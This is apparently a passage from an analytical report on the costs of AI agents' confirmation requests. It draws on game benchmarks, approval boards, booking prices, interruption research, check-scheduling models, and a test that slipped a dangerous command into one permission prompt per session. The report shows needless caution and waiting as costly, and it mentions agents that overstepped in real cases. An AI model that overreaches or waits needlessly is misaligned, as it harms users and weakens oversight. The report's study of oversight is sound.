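Wen, Ye and colleagues (*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, 2025) tested agents in three games: crossing a busy road, steering a snake towards food, and cooking with a partner. Each game moved forward at a fixed rate. If the agent didn't reply in time, the game applied a default action, which was to keep moving in the same direction or, in the cooking game, to stand still. The researchers measured time in tokens, the word fragments a language model produces one after another, so that hardware speed would not affect the results.

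One study compared an agent that planned at length with a fast agent that had to answer at every step. It also tested a combined agent, in which a fast model chose each move while reading the unfinished notes of a slower one. When the time allowed per step was cut from 32,000 tokens to 4,000, the planning agent's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.92 to 0.05, while the combined agent's fell only from 0.90 to 0.58. The time limit did not affect the fast agent, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games got harder. A real-time test with six minutes per step gave a similar ranking. Across its three games, the planning agent scored between 0 and 0.12, and the combined agent between 0.45 and 0.89.

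Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, ran the same games with the clock stopped and with it running. Their benchmark has 180 tasks across six games, and they used 60 of them for the final scores. With the clock stopped, GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model that took about 19 seconds per reply, beat a fast model called Jev in five of the six games. With the clock running, it scored 1.51 out of 100, while Jev, which replied in about half a second, scored 13.51. Several other models replied faster than Jev but scored lower, and no model averaged more than 16.62.

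In one of Pan and colleagues' examples, a correct decision became wrong before it took effect. A model playing the snake game chose a left turn that was safe when it looked at the board. But the model took 824 milliseconds to answer and the snake moved every 667 milliseconds, so the snake was one square further on when it turned, and the turn killed it. Pan and colleagues call the time between looking and acting the "action age". Approvals can go out of date in the same way. If a manager approves a purchase at a price the agent saw six hours ago, that price may no longer be available, so the agent needs to check it again before buying.

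A third study, *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes failure by action, such as stepping in front of a car, from failure by inaction, such as being hit by a car while still deciding. The researchers used three methods to train a small model to play Frogger, a road-crossing game, and tested it on a round trip it had not practised.

| Training | Tokens per step | Failed by action | Failed by inaction | Succeeded |
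|---|---|---|---|---|
| The game waits for the agent | 400 | 0.0% | 50.8% | 49.2% |
| | 50 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| The agent must answer at every step | 400 | 2.8% | 0.0% | 97.2% |
| | 50 | 75.8% | 0.0% | 24.2% |
| The agent learns when to stop thinking | 400 | 2.0% | 3.4% | 94.6% |
| | 50 | 11.7% | 19.0% | 69.3% |

The agent trained in a game that waits for each move never made a wrong move, but it never won at the higher speed. Counting only wrong moves would have made it look perfectly safe. Deployers make the same mistake when they record harmful actions but not missed deadlines.

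These tests measure slow reasoning, not caution. None of the agents was choosing a reversible option or waiting for a person's permission, and the scores can't be used to calculate what is lost when an agent asks for confirmation. The games also penalize delay much more than most office work does. Schneider and colleagues point out that in coding and most other computer use, little changes until the agent acts. Their experiment used a single model with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Pan and colleagues gave their models written descriptions of the games instead of images.

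The tests do support the more limited inference that the harm from a delay depends on how long it is compared with the pace of events, and on what happens by default in the meantime. The same confirmation request can therefore be almost harmless in one job and ruinous in another. A file in a holding folder is as safe after six hours as after six seconds, but a snake that keeps moving in a straight line soon hits a wall.

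Careful thought also causes less delay if it happens before the agent has to act. Pan and colleagues had a slower model, GPT-6.1-sol, study Jev's failures between games, try out corrections in paused copies and write instructions for the next attempt. After two rounds, Jev's score rose from 13.51 to 24.19, without the slower model's help during play. A deployer could similarly decide in advance which repairs an agent may make during an outage. But the method relied on replaying the same situation many times, and Pan and colleagues note that this may not be possible where actions are irreversible.

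### Approval delays in software companies

Many companies require a senior manager or a committee, often called a change advisory board, to approve each change to their software before it goes live. This practice caused delays long before companies had AI agents, and it is the best-studied parallel to an agent that must ask before taking an irreversible action.

DORA's *Streamlining change approval* summarises long-running research on how companies release software. Approval by people outside the team slowed releases, and the researchers found no evidence that it reduced the share of changes that failed. Slow approval may even add risk, because teams then release changes in larger batches, and DORA's data supported the hypothesis that this leads to more failures. An agent that collects fifty actions for one approval could create the same problem, because one mistake among fifty is harder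 to spot and to undo.

There is less evidence about emergencies. The closest comes from *Accelerate*, a 2018 book by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, which Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes. Companies that required outside approval took longer to restore service after a failure and to release changes, and their changes failed about as often as those of other companies. Because this compares different companies, it doesn't show how requiring a person's approval would change the outcome of a given outage.

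Such comparisons can mislead, because companies with fragile systems may be the ones that introduce approval boards. Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, which dates the book's data to 2014–2017, mentions that companies sometimes set up boards after a series of failed releases. A board could then reduce failures at a company that started with more of them, and the comparison would still show no benefit. The link between approval and slower releases is easier to believe, since waiting for a committee takes time however fragile the software is.

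High Scalability's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (2023) quotes a review by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which found that the boards approved over 90% of the major changes they examined. Some had not rejected a single change in 2019. A board that never rejects a change isn't stopping bad ones itself, and each change still has to wait. But people may prepare their changes more carefully when they know someone will examine them, so High Scalability goes a little too far in concluding that a board which approves everything is not a control at all.

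Review can still be worthwhile. Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports that effective change management was associated with much better availability, meaning that systems were running more of the time, but that sending every change to a board regardless of risk was not. DORA recommends that a colleague review each change while the work is still in progress, with automated tests to catch errors early. An agent's confirmation request is closer to a colleague's review if it goes to the person already working with the agent, and closer to a board's if it goes to a distant manager.

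None of these sources gives a typical figure for the delay, in hours or dollars, that a deployer could use. DORA suggests that companies record how long their changes wait for outside approval. A deployer can calculate the same figure for an agent if its log records when it sent each request and when it received the answer.

### The price of a refundable booking

Airlines and hotels often sell the same seat or room at both a refundable and a nonrefundable rate. The difference is the market price of keeping the choice open.

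Escobari and Jindapon (2014), in *Price Discrimination through Refund Contracts in Airlines*, collected fares for 96 US domestic flights that left on one day in June 2006. Refundable fares were on average 51% higher than non-refundable ones. The gap was widest well before departure and shrank mainly in the last two weeks, as travellers became surer of their plans. A week before departure, it was still about three times as large as on the last day. Only one airline flew each route non-stop, so the premium may have been higher than it would be with competition.

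Hotels charge less than airlines for flexibility. *Sticky price for declining risk?* (Lacetera, Piga and Zirulia, 2024) analysed about 25 million room offers from some 3,500 hotels in France, Britain, the United States and Canada. The premium for a refundable rate was roughly 10% to 15% of the full price. Unlike the airline premium, it hardly fell as the date of the stay approached, although guests were by then less likely to cancel.

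A simple calculation shows when the premium is worth paying. Let R be the refundable price, N the non-refundable price and q the chance that the traveller cancels. The refundable booking costs R × (1 − q) on average, because the traveller gets the money back after cancelling. The non-refundable one always costs N. The refundable booking is therefore cheaper on average when

q > (R − N) / R

The right-hand side is the premium as a share of the full price. At a hotel with a premium of 10% to 15%, the traveller needs a 10% to 15% chance of cancelling to break even. For a refundable airline ticket that costs 51% more, the break-even chance is about 34%. Twenty-three days ahead, one New York hotel in the study charged $415 for a refundable room and $376 for a non-refundable one, so the premium was $39 and the break-even chance was 9.4%.

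Many hotel guests seem to pay too much for refundable rates. Drawing on earlier estimates, Lacetera and colleagues used cancellation chances of between 2% and 8% for bookings close to the stay. In their model, a guest who correctly judges the chance of cancelling would pay about €18 extra to make a €200 room refundable if that chance is 8%, and about €4 if it is 2%. But the average premium at four-star hotels in France never fell below €25. They suggest that some guests overestimate how likely they are to cancel, and that hotels set prices with these guests in mind. An agent that always buys the refundable rate would make the same choice as these guests.

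The traveller may also be able to wait and book once the plans are certain. Waiting avoids the premium, but the price may rise or the room may sell out. If D is the average delay cost for a trip that does go ahead, waiting costs (N + D) × (1 − q). Comparing this with R × (1 − q) shows that paying for the refundable rate beats waiting when

R − N < D

A traveller who cancels pays nothing under either option, so the chance of cancelling doesn't affect the choice between the two. It still matters when comparing them with the non-refundable rate.

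Suppose the traveller will know in a week whether the New York trip is going ahead. In the meantime the price will rise by an average of $14, and there is a 10% chance that the room will sell out and a comparable one will cost $150 more. The delay cost is $14 + $15 = $29, which is less than the $39 premium, so waiting is better than paying it. If the chance of selling out is 20%, the delay cost is $44, and paying the premium is better. The table gives the average cost of each option for two chances of cancelling.

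| Chance of cancelling | Non-refundable now | Refundable now | Wait, delay cost $29 | Wait, delay cost $44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $376 | $394 | $385 | $399 |
| 12% | $376 | $365 | $356 | $370 |

In both cases, the irreversible booking is the cheapest option if the chance of cancelling is 5% and the most expensive if it is 12%. A deployer whose agent makes hundreds of bookings can work out its cancellation rate from past trips and set the rule accordingly, since the average cost matters over many bookings. Someone who books one expensive trip might reasonably pay more than the average justifies to avoid a large loss.

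A refundable booking has some value even if the trip is certain, because the guest can cancel and rebook when the price falls. *Strategic consumer behavior in online hotel booking*, an experiment in which people chose between hypothetical room rates, found that free cancellation was worth more to those who expected a price drop. Lacetera and colleagues cite a study that found no sign of guests canceling and rebooking in this way. An agent could easily check prices every day, but if many agents did so, hotels would probably stop offering both rates.

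A traveller can usually cancel a refundable booking until one to seven days before the stay. After that, it is as irreversible as the cheaper non-refundable booking, and the traveller has paid extra for an option that has expired. An agent that pays for flexibility therefore has to check whether the trip is still on before the cancellation deadline.

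## Counting the time that confirmation requests take

A confirmation request makes the agent wait and takes up a person's time, and the two amounts can be very different. In the clean-up job, the email goes out forty minutes late, but the manager spends only a minute on the request. A deployer needs to total them separately. More requests usually increase both totals, but some checks save more time than they take because they catch a mistake before the agent builds on it.

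### The parts of a request

| Part | What happens | Who loses time |
|---|---|---|
| Idle time | The agent waits until the person turns to the request | The task |
| Interruption | The person breaks off other work and finds the request | The person |
| Reading | The person works out what the agent wants to do | Both |
| Deciding | The person judges whether to allow it | Both |
| Return | The person picks up the earlier work again | The person |

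The interruption happens while the agent is idle, so the task is delayed by the idle time plus the time the person takes to read the request and decide. The person loses the time taken by the interruption, reading and deciding, but not the idle time. Someone who watches the agent can answer almost at once and has no other work to return to, but loses all the time spent watching.

Both totals grow with the number of requests. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, analysed 13.5 million sessions of the coding agent GitHub Copilot from one week in June 2026. The median session had 13 tool calls, the average was 43.6, and one session in ten had more than 111. Requiring approval for every call would therefore create an average of about 44 requests per session. If 77% of the calls are read-only, as in one of the DeltaBox tests, exempting them would still leave about ten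 requests.

The closest measurements of idle time come from SyFI TraceLab, a public collection of Claude Code and Codex logs at the University of Washington. Half of the waits for a user's next message lasted less than 1.4 minutes, and 90% lasted less than 15.2 minutes. The average was 39.5 minutes, because one wait in a hundred lasted more than 11 hours. These users were writing new instructions, which takes more thought than answering yes or no, but a permission prompt can go unanswered just as long if the user has gone home.

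The SyFI TraceLab logs also record the extra time each Codex tool call took beyond the tool's own running time, including any wait for approval. This extra time averaged 1.38 seconds, but in 90% of calls it was at most 0.31 seconds. That is too short for anyone to read a prompt, so most calls evidently ran without one. The average therefore doesn't show how long users take to answer when the agent does ask.

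A person who is already at the screen may need only seconds to confirm an action. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) gives timings for CowPilot, a system in which a user can take over from a web-browsing agent. On standard tasks, the agent worked for an average of 93.1 seconds and the user for 23.9. On free-form tasks, the averages were 71.7 and 13.8 seconds. The users were correcting the agent's work, which probably takes longer than approving a single action. They were neutral on whether the agent had saved them time.

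### Interruption and return

Laboratory studies measure the return to a task by the resumption lag, the time from the end of an interruption to the first action in the original task. In *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008) had 12 students program a simulated video recorder and repeatedly switched them to tracking a moving target. The students took 1.55 seconds to make their next click after an interruption, compared with 0.95 seconds between clicks without interruption, so each interruption delayed the next click by 0.6 seconds. In a second experiment, the lag grew with the length of the interruption but levelled off once interruptions lasted roughly 15 to 25 seconds.

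Other experiments also found short lags. *Opportune moments for task interruptions* reports lags of 0.49 to 0.64 seconds, depending on when the interruption came. In *The Impact of a Mnemonic Acronym on Learning*, people took 2.1 seconds to resume a practised procedure after a short interruption and 4.2 seconds after a long one.

In offices, the times are far longer. Iqbal and Horvitz logged the computer use of 27 Microsoft employees for two weeks (*Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, 2007). When an email or chat alert drew the employees away from a task, they spent nearly 10 minutes on average on the alert and whatever they looked at next, then took another 10 to 15 minutes to get back to focused work on the task. After 27% of the interruptions, getting back took more than two hours. *Task Interruption in Software Development Projects* (2018) analyzed 4,910 task records from 17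 developers and found that they never resumed 29% of the tasks they had broken off, though many of those breaks were their own choice.

The laboratory figure covers only the time needed to remember the next step in a simple task. The office figure includes everything people did before they returned, much of it useful, such as answering other emails. Neither study involved permission prompts. A prompt in the window where someone is already working with the agent probably resembles the laboratory case, while a message to a manager busy with something else is closer to the office case.

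Multiplying the office figure by the number of requests can also overstate the time lost. Ten requests at 25 minutes each would add up to more than four hours, but if they arrive a minute apart, the person leaves the other work only once. Grouping requests therefore reduces interruptions, but it carries the risk that comes with large batches. How quickly people respond also depends on how the request arrives. Iqbal and Horvitz found that people responded to 71% of chat alerts within 15 seconds, but to only 41% of email alerts.

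### When an extra check saves time

If an agent makes a mistake early in a long task and nobody looks until the end, someone has to find the mistake and the agent has to repeat everything that followed. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a model of this trade-off after watching eight people supervise agents on five tasks each. The participants usually went through the same sequence, which the researchers call confirmation, diagnosis, correction and redo:

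1. They checked whether the result looked right.
2. If it didn't, they went through the agent's steps from the beginning to find the first wrong one.
3. They told the agent how to fix it.
4. They waited while the agent repeated the work from that step on.

The model calculates the expected time for any schedule of checks. Suppose the person has confirmed everything up to step i, and the agent will next ask after step j. The expected time from there to the end of the task is

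T[i, j] = c + P(no error) × T*[j] + Σ P(first error at m) × (D + f + R + T*[m − 1])

The sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j. Here c is the time to confirm the result at step j, D is the time to inspect steps i + 1 to m, f is the time to explain the correction, and R is the time the agent takes to redo steps m to j. T*[j] is the expected time to finish from step j if the remaining checks are in the best places. The person always spends time on the check. If the result is right, the task continues from step j. If it is wrong, the person and the agent find and repair the first error and continue from the last correct step.

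In an example with invented figures, an agent collects sales data and then draws charts from them. Each step takes 200 seconds and is correct 80% of the time. Confirming takes 20 seconds, inspecting a step takes 10, and explaining a correction takes 30.

Once the person has confirmed the data, only the charts remain. The expected time for them, x, is

x = 20 + 0.2 × (10 + 30 + 200 + x), so x = 85 seconds

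The x on the right is there because the second attempt also needs a check and may also be wrong. With a check after each step, the expected time for the whole task, y, is

y = 20 + 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × (10 + 30 + 200 + y), so y = 170 seconds

With a single check at the end, there is a 20% chance that the data are wrong, in which case the agent has to redo both steps. There is a 16% chance that the data are right and the charts wrong. The expected time, z, is

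z = 20 + 0.2 × (10 + 30 + 400 + z) + 0.16 × (20 + 30 + 200 + 85), so z = 202 seconds

These totals leave out the 400 seconds of the agent's first attempt, which is the same either way. The extra check saves 32 seconds on average. If each step succeeded 98% of the time, the extra check would waste time, because the schedule with two checks would take 51 seconds and the schedule with one would take 35. The schedules take equally long when each step succeeds about 91% of the time.

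For longer tasks, the model works backwards from the final check, finding the best place for the next check after each step. In a simulated image-editing task with 16 steps, it placed a check after nearly every step when each step succeeded 70% of the time or less. When each step succeeded 99% of the time, it kept only the final check. An agent with that success rate would still get about 15% of tasks wrong, since 0.99^16 is about 0.85.

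Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedules on 48 people. Each participant supervised a simulated agent on shopping, image-editing and cooking-game tasks, once with checks where the model placed them and once with a check only at the end. Tasks took an average of 264.70 seconds with the single check and 228.86 seconds with the model's checks, which is 13.54% less. Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks and seven preferred the single check.

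The time saved depended on where the mistake occurred. Intermediate checks reduced the time by about 29% when the mistake came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when it came late. Every task in the comparison contained a mistake. At the success rates the researchers assumed, between 87.5% and 93% per step, about a third of real runs would contain none, and extra checks could only slow those runs down. With more reliable agents, the checks would save even less time.

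Most of the time saved was time spent waiting for the agent. Participants spent longer confirming, and although diagnosis took 17% less time, that saved only about four seconds per task. Someone who does other work while the agent runs might therefore gain nothing. The participants also had no other work to return to. If switching to each check and back added a minute in the sales example, a single check would be faster than two (292 seconds versus 320).

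The model also assumes that the person always recognises a wrong result and that the agent can repair any error by redoing the work. In the first study, participants missed an existing error in five of 40 trials, and people look less closely at requests they see often. Redoing the work can't repair an irreversible action, so there is no redo time to put into the formula. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. The 99% result is therefore a reason to drop checks on reversible work, but not the check before a permanent deletion.

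### Several agents and one person

A person who runs several agents may receive a second request before answering the first. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this situation for agents that lack a piece of information. In its main example, each agent handles a purchase for the same manager and needs to know something like the longest acceptable delivery time. The agent can search old orders for the answer, ask the manager, or continue with work that doesn't depend on it. The manager is available only some of the time and answers one question per period.

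Each unfinished task has a delay weight, w, which is the penalty for each period until the task is complete, like the loss per minute in an outage. Each search adds a penalty of c, each question adds κ because it interrupts the manager, and each answer adds η because it takes the manager's time. The best policy has the lowest expected total penalty.

An agent that has asked can keep searching while it waits and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. If it has no other work to do, another search is worthwhile when

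q × (η + w/a) > c

where q is the chance that the search succeeds and a is the chance that the manager is available in a given period. A successful search saves the manager's answer and an average wait of 1/a periods. Suppose that w and η are both 1, a is 0.5 and c is 0.1. There is a 60% chance that the answer is in the records, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success, so it is worth 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, far more than it costs. Each failure makes it less likely that the answer is there at all. After five failures, q is about 2% and the next search is worth only 0.07, so the agent should stop.

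An agent with other work to do may be right to ask sooner, because the manager can answer while it works. Being able to withdraw a question can also make early asking worthwhile. In one example, this option reduced the total cost from 3.60 to 3.55 but raised the chance from 50% to 75% that the manager would have to answer. Asking few questions is therefore not a reliable sign that an agent uses people's time well.

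The manager also has to choose which question to answer first. Wang and colleagues prove that it isn't always optimal to score each task on its own urgency and its own chance of a successful search, then answer the highest score first, however the score is calculated. In their example, the manager is always available, one search settles whether the answer is in the records, and no agent has other work.

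| Task | Delay weight | Chance that the answer is in the records |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

Suppose there are only tasks A and B. The first period costs the same whichever question the manager answers, so only the later costs matter. If she answers A first, there is a 90% chance that B's search fails and B waits another period. That period costs 1.1 including the fees for the question and the answer, so the expected cost is 0.99. If she answers B first, there is a 25% chance that A has to wait, at a cost of 4.1. The expected cost is then 1.025, so she should answer A first.

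When task C is also present, answering A first will probably leave both B and C waiting, and the expected later cost is 2.04. If she answers B first, A will probably resolve without her and leave her free for C, so the expected later cost is 1.75. She should now answer B first, even though A and B haven't changed.

The result depends on agents being able to find answers for themselves. An agent that needs permission often can't do this unless a written rule already grants the permission. Wang and colleagues show that when no search can succeed and the agents have no other work, the manager should use the simple ranking and answer the task with the highest delay weight first. A deployer whose agents only send permission prompts may therefore need just a queue ordered by urgency.

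For the general case, Wang and colleagues propose a policy that estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other by sharing one person. They tested it on 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks. Its cost was on average 0.07% above the lowest possible, and lower than that of three common rules:

| Rule | Average saving from the new policy |
|---|---|
| Never search, and ask the most urgent question first | 18.2% |
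| Search once, then ask | 28.7% |
| Never search, and ask in random order | 30.6% |

Most of this saving comes from weighing searching against asking, not from coordinating the agents. The new policy improved by only 1.1% on a policy that weighed the two for each task separately, as if each task had its own manager. Coordination mattered more as the number of tasks grew, and with 48 tasks it saved 12.1%. These percentages refer to a total of penalties for delay, searching and asking, and the researchers chose the size of each penalty, so they don't translate into hours of a manager's time.

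In a case study, agents running GPT-6.1-sol chose suppliers for four purchases at a time, and a script played the manager. The agents made all 640 choices correctly, so the policies differed only in cost. The new policy had the lowest cost, or tied for it, in all four settings. When the manager was always available and searching was expensive, it cost the same as asking every question at once. When she was available a quarter of the time and searching was expensive, it saved an average of 11.2% compared with asking every question. This evidence is weak, because the savings had a standard deviation of 27.2 percentage points across the ten sets of purchases. A real manager may also give wrong answers, which the script never did.

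### A 25% rise in code changes

The models show how confirmation requests could take up time, but not how much time they take in a working company. One hint comes from automated review, in which a second model checks each action in place of a person. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users on the company's Teams and Enterprise plans who adopted automated review submit about 25% more pull requests, which are sets of code changes proposed for inclusion in a project.

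If the whole difference came from removing prompts, each change would take 1/1.25, or 80%, of the time it took before. Prompts would then have taken a fifth of the working time, or 96 minutes of an eight-hour day. Anthropic says users face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day. A hundred prompts at ten seconds each would take about 17 minutes, so reading and deciding could explain only a small part of the difference. Interruptions and idle agents would have to explain the rest. That is possible, since an agent that stops at a prompt just after its user leaves for the day may sit idle all night. Anthropic attributes the extra output to tasks running longer without interruption.

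But the adopters chose automated review themselves. Teams that already write a lot of code, or whose work suits agents that run unattended, have the most to gain from it and may have been submitting more pull requests before they switched. Anthropic, which sells the product, mentions no adjustment for this and doesn't explain how it calculated the 25%. Pull requests also vary in size and value, so a 25% rise in their number doesn't necessarily mean 25% more useful work. The figure makes it plausible that prompts substantially reduce some teams' output, but 25% isn't a reliable estimate of what a particular deployer loses. A company with enough teams could get a better estimate by turning on automated review for a random half of them and comparing the two groups' output.

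## Checking whether users still read the requests

The time users spend on confirmation requests protects a deployer only if they read what they approve. The approval rate, the share of requests that users accept, is the easiest figure to look up. A deployer can learn very little from it about whether users are reading, because most requests are harmless and even someone who read every request carefully would approve nearly all of them.

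Suppose an agent sends 1,000 requests, of which five are harmful. A careful manager rejects those five and another 25 that are harmless but unwanted, while a careless manager rejects 30 at random. Both approve 97% of requests, but the careful manager catches all the harmful ones and the careless manager catches an average of 3% of them. The approval rate limits the share of harmful requests that could have been caught only when there are more harmful requests than rejections. For example, if 5% of all requests were harmful and people rejected 3% of all requests, they could have stopped at most 60% of the harmful ones.

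In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported in March in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Rejections fell from 7% to 3%, either because users were paying less attention or because the agent was proposing fewer things they objected to. Users are willing to refuse, since they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks.

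Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many people approve single prompts by reflex. That may be right, but a plan contains far more to disagree with than a command to run some tests, and people may reject a plan just to ask for changes. Telling agreement from inattention requires showing people a request they ought to refuse and counting how many refuse it.

### One dangerous command per session

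Anthropic commissioned such a test and published it when announcing that automated review would become the default in Claude Code. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text was changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

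The testers stopped the command 143 times (13.6%). Automated review blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved, and allowed six that testers stopped.

| | Automated review blocked it | Automated review allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both checks together would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for automated review alone, because the testers caught only 5% of the commands that automated review missed.

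With so many testers, chance could shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. How well the figure represents ordinary users is less certain. The testers had no projects of their own at risk, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. They were also new to the code, which makes it harder to notice a command that doesn't belong. But people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated. These effects work in opposite directions, and nobody has measured their size.

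The comparison with automated review needs more caution because Anthropic sells the product that did better. Its article doesn't list the commands, and clearly dangerous ones would favor a system built to block destructive actions. An earlier version of the system missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. The article also doesn't give the share of harmless commands that the testers and the automated review stopped in this study, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

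An approval also doesn't prove that the tester failed to read the prompt, because some testers may have read the command without understanding it. The result is the same for a deployer, but the remedy is different, since clearer wording can only help people who read the prompt.

Testers also caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session. They stopped about 17% of those that came early, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Automated review blocked the same share throughout. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people rather than track each person's attention over time. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the command's position at random. If the position wasn't random, the late group may contain more people who click quickly, because they get through more prompts. The decline is plausible, but this difference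 between the groups could account for part of it.

### A test in which people refused more often

People did much better in an independent experiment the same month. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 11 actions that were necessary for what the user had asked and 7 that went beyond it, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group, which had to approve or deny every action, blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the request and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones.

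Several differences could explain the gap between 59.6% and 13.6%. Yan's participants only had to supervise, and they saw a plain description of each action instead of a line of code. There were only 18 prompts, and more than a third of them should have been refused. The actions were also milder than a destructive command, so some approvals were reasonable. 88% of participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

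A second group received fewer prompts because a model had already allowed eight of the necessary actions. Seven of the ten remaining prompts were for actions that went too far. If people approve carelessly because there are too many prompts and too few deserve a refusal, this group should have done better, but it blocked 53.9%. The session took about 11 minutes, which may be too short for anyone to tire. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people will read carefully once they get fewer prompts.

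### Why people stop noticing

Researchers studied warnings long before AI agents existed, and they describe at least three reasons people come to miss important ones. The reasons overlap but call for different remedies.

The first is habituation. In *Tuning out security warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) used brain scans and eye tracking to measure people's attention to computer warnings over a five-day working week. Attention declined with repetition and recovered only partly overnight. In a three-week field experiment, people also became substantially less likely to heed permission warnings, but the decline was much smaller when the warnings' appearance kept changing. BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018) reports a 20% gain from slight changes in appearance.

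People can habituate to warnings very quickly. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review, cites a study in which the time people spent on a message dropped from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures. *When information security depends on font size* notes that habituation can also spread to warnings a person has never seen, if they resemble familiar ones. This is a particular problem for agents, because a request to delete a database usually appears in the same box, with the same buttons, as a request to list a folder.

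Some warnings still work despite habituation. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings shown by the Firefox and Chrome browsers. Users continued past a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious sites and a quarter of Chrome's. They continued past a third of Firefox's warnings about insecure connections, but 70% of Chrome's. When Google later redesigned Chrome's connection warning, the share of users who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%, so design evidently matters a great deal. Most people see such warnings far less often than a programmer sees permission prompts, so the browser results probably show what a rare and well-designed request could achieve.

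Prescribing software in hospitals and clinics warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations, often many times a day, and earlier studies found that doctors override between 49% and 96% of alerts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) used three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians to compare two explanations for this. If clinicians were overloaded, they would accept fewer alerts when they received many at once or when many were uninformative. If they were desensitised, which is much the same as being habituated, they would respond well to a new alert and then gradually stop.

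The records supported the overload explanation. Clinicians' likelihood of accepting a given reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder per patient visit, and by 10% for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients they saw made no difference. Of six new reminders, only the one for flu vaccination lost its effect after an early peak, and it probably became less relevant as patients got vaccinated elsewhere.

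Other clinical studies have had conflicting results. Ancker and colleagues cite one in which the response rate to a new alert fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, which looks like desensitisation. They also cite a review that found no link between the number of alerts and the share overridden. Many overrides are correct because the doctor has information that the software lacks, so an override rate, like an approval rate, can't separate good decisions from careless ones. None of these studies can show how many of the ignored alerts mattered.

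The third explanation applies even to people who look carefully. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searching for a target missed it 7% of the time when it was present in half the trials, and 30% of the time when it was present in only 1% of them. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the same effect.

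*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It separated sensitivity, a searcher's ability to tell a target from everything else, from the criterion, the amount of evidence the searcher wants before reporting a target. Rarity had a large effect on the criterion, making searchers more reluctant to report a target, but no reliable effect on sensitivity.

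In the standard model of such decisions, this reluctance reduces false alarms but increases misses. With an invented sensitivity of 2.5 (in the model's units) and Wolfe's two miss rates, a person who misses 7% of targets would raise a false alarm on about 15% of the harmless cases. If the same person adopts a stricter criterion and misses 30%, false alarms drop to about 2%. When targets are rare, someone who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should adopt the stricter criterion. But for a deployer, a miss is worse than a false alarm, because wrongly approving a harmful command might destroy the only copy of a lease, while wrongly refusing a harmless one wastes a few moments.

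Caruso and colleagues also found that the shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that nothing was there. Users of agents may likewise learn to expect nothing wrong, since nearly every approval turns out harmless. The comparison is limited, because finding a shape in a picture differs from judging a command. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can happen when journals are more likely to publish striking results.

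Anthropic's experiment can't show which explanation accounts for the testers' misses, because both habituation and the rare-target effect would produce a decline over 50 prompts. If habituation is the main cause, changing how high-risk requests look should help. If overload is the main cause, removing repeated and uninformative requests should help more. But if rarity is the cause, even an attentive reader will miss some harmful requests.

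### When extra requests reduce protection

If every request weakens attention to the others, adding requests can let more harm through. Let H be the expected harm behind the original requests, meaning the average loss if nobody checked them, and let A be the expected harm behind the added ones. Suppose people catch 17% of harmful actions when there are few requests and 5% when there are many. They prevent 0.17 × H before the addition and 0.05 × (H + A) after it. The two are equal when

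A = (0.17 / 0.05 − 1) × H = 2.4 × H

The added requests must therefore cover at least 2.4 times as much expected harm as the original ones to leave the deployer no worse off, before counting anyone's time.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent asks for approval ten times per session, about deletions and outgoing emails. These requests carry $100 of expected harm, and users prevent $17 of it. The deployer then adds 90 requests about routine edits, which carry $20 of expected harm in total. If the catch rate falls to 5%, users prevent only $6 of the combined $120. For them to prevent $17 again at that rate, the added requests would have to carry $240 of expected harm.

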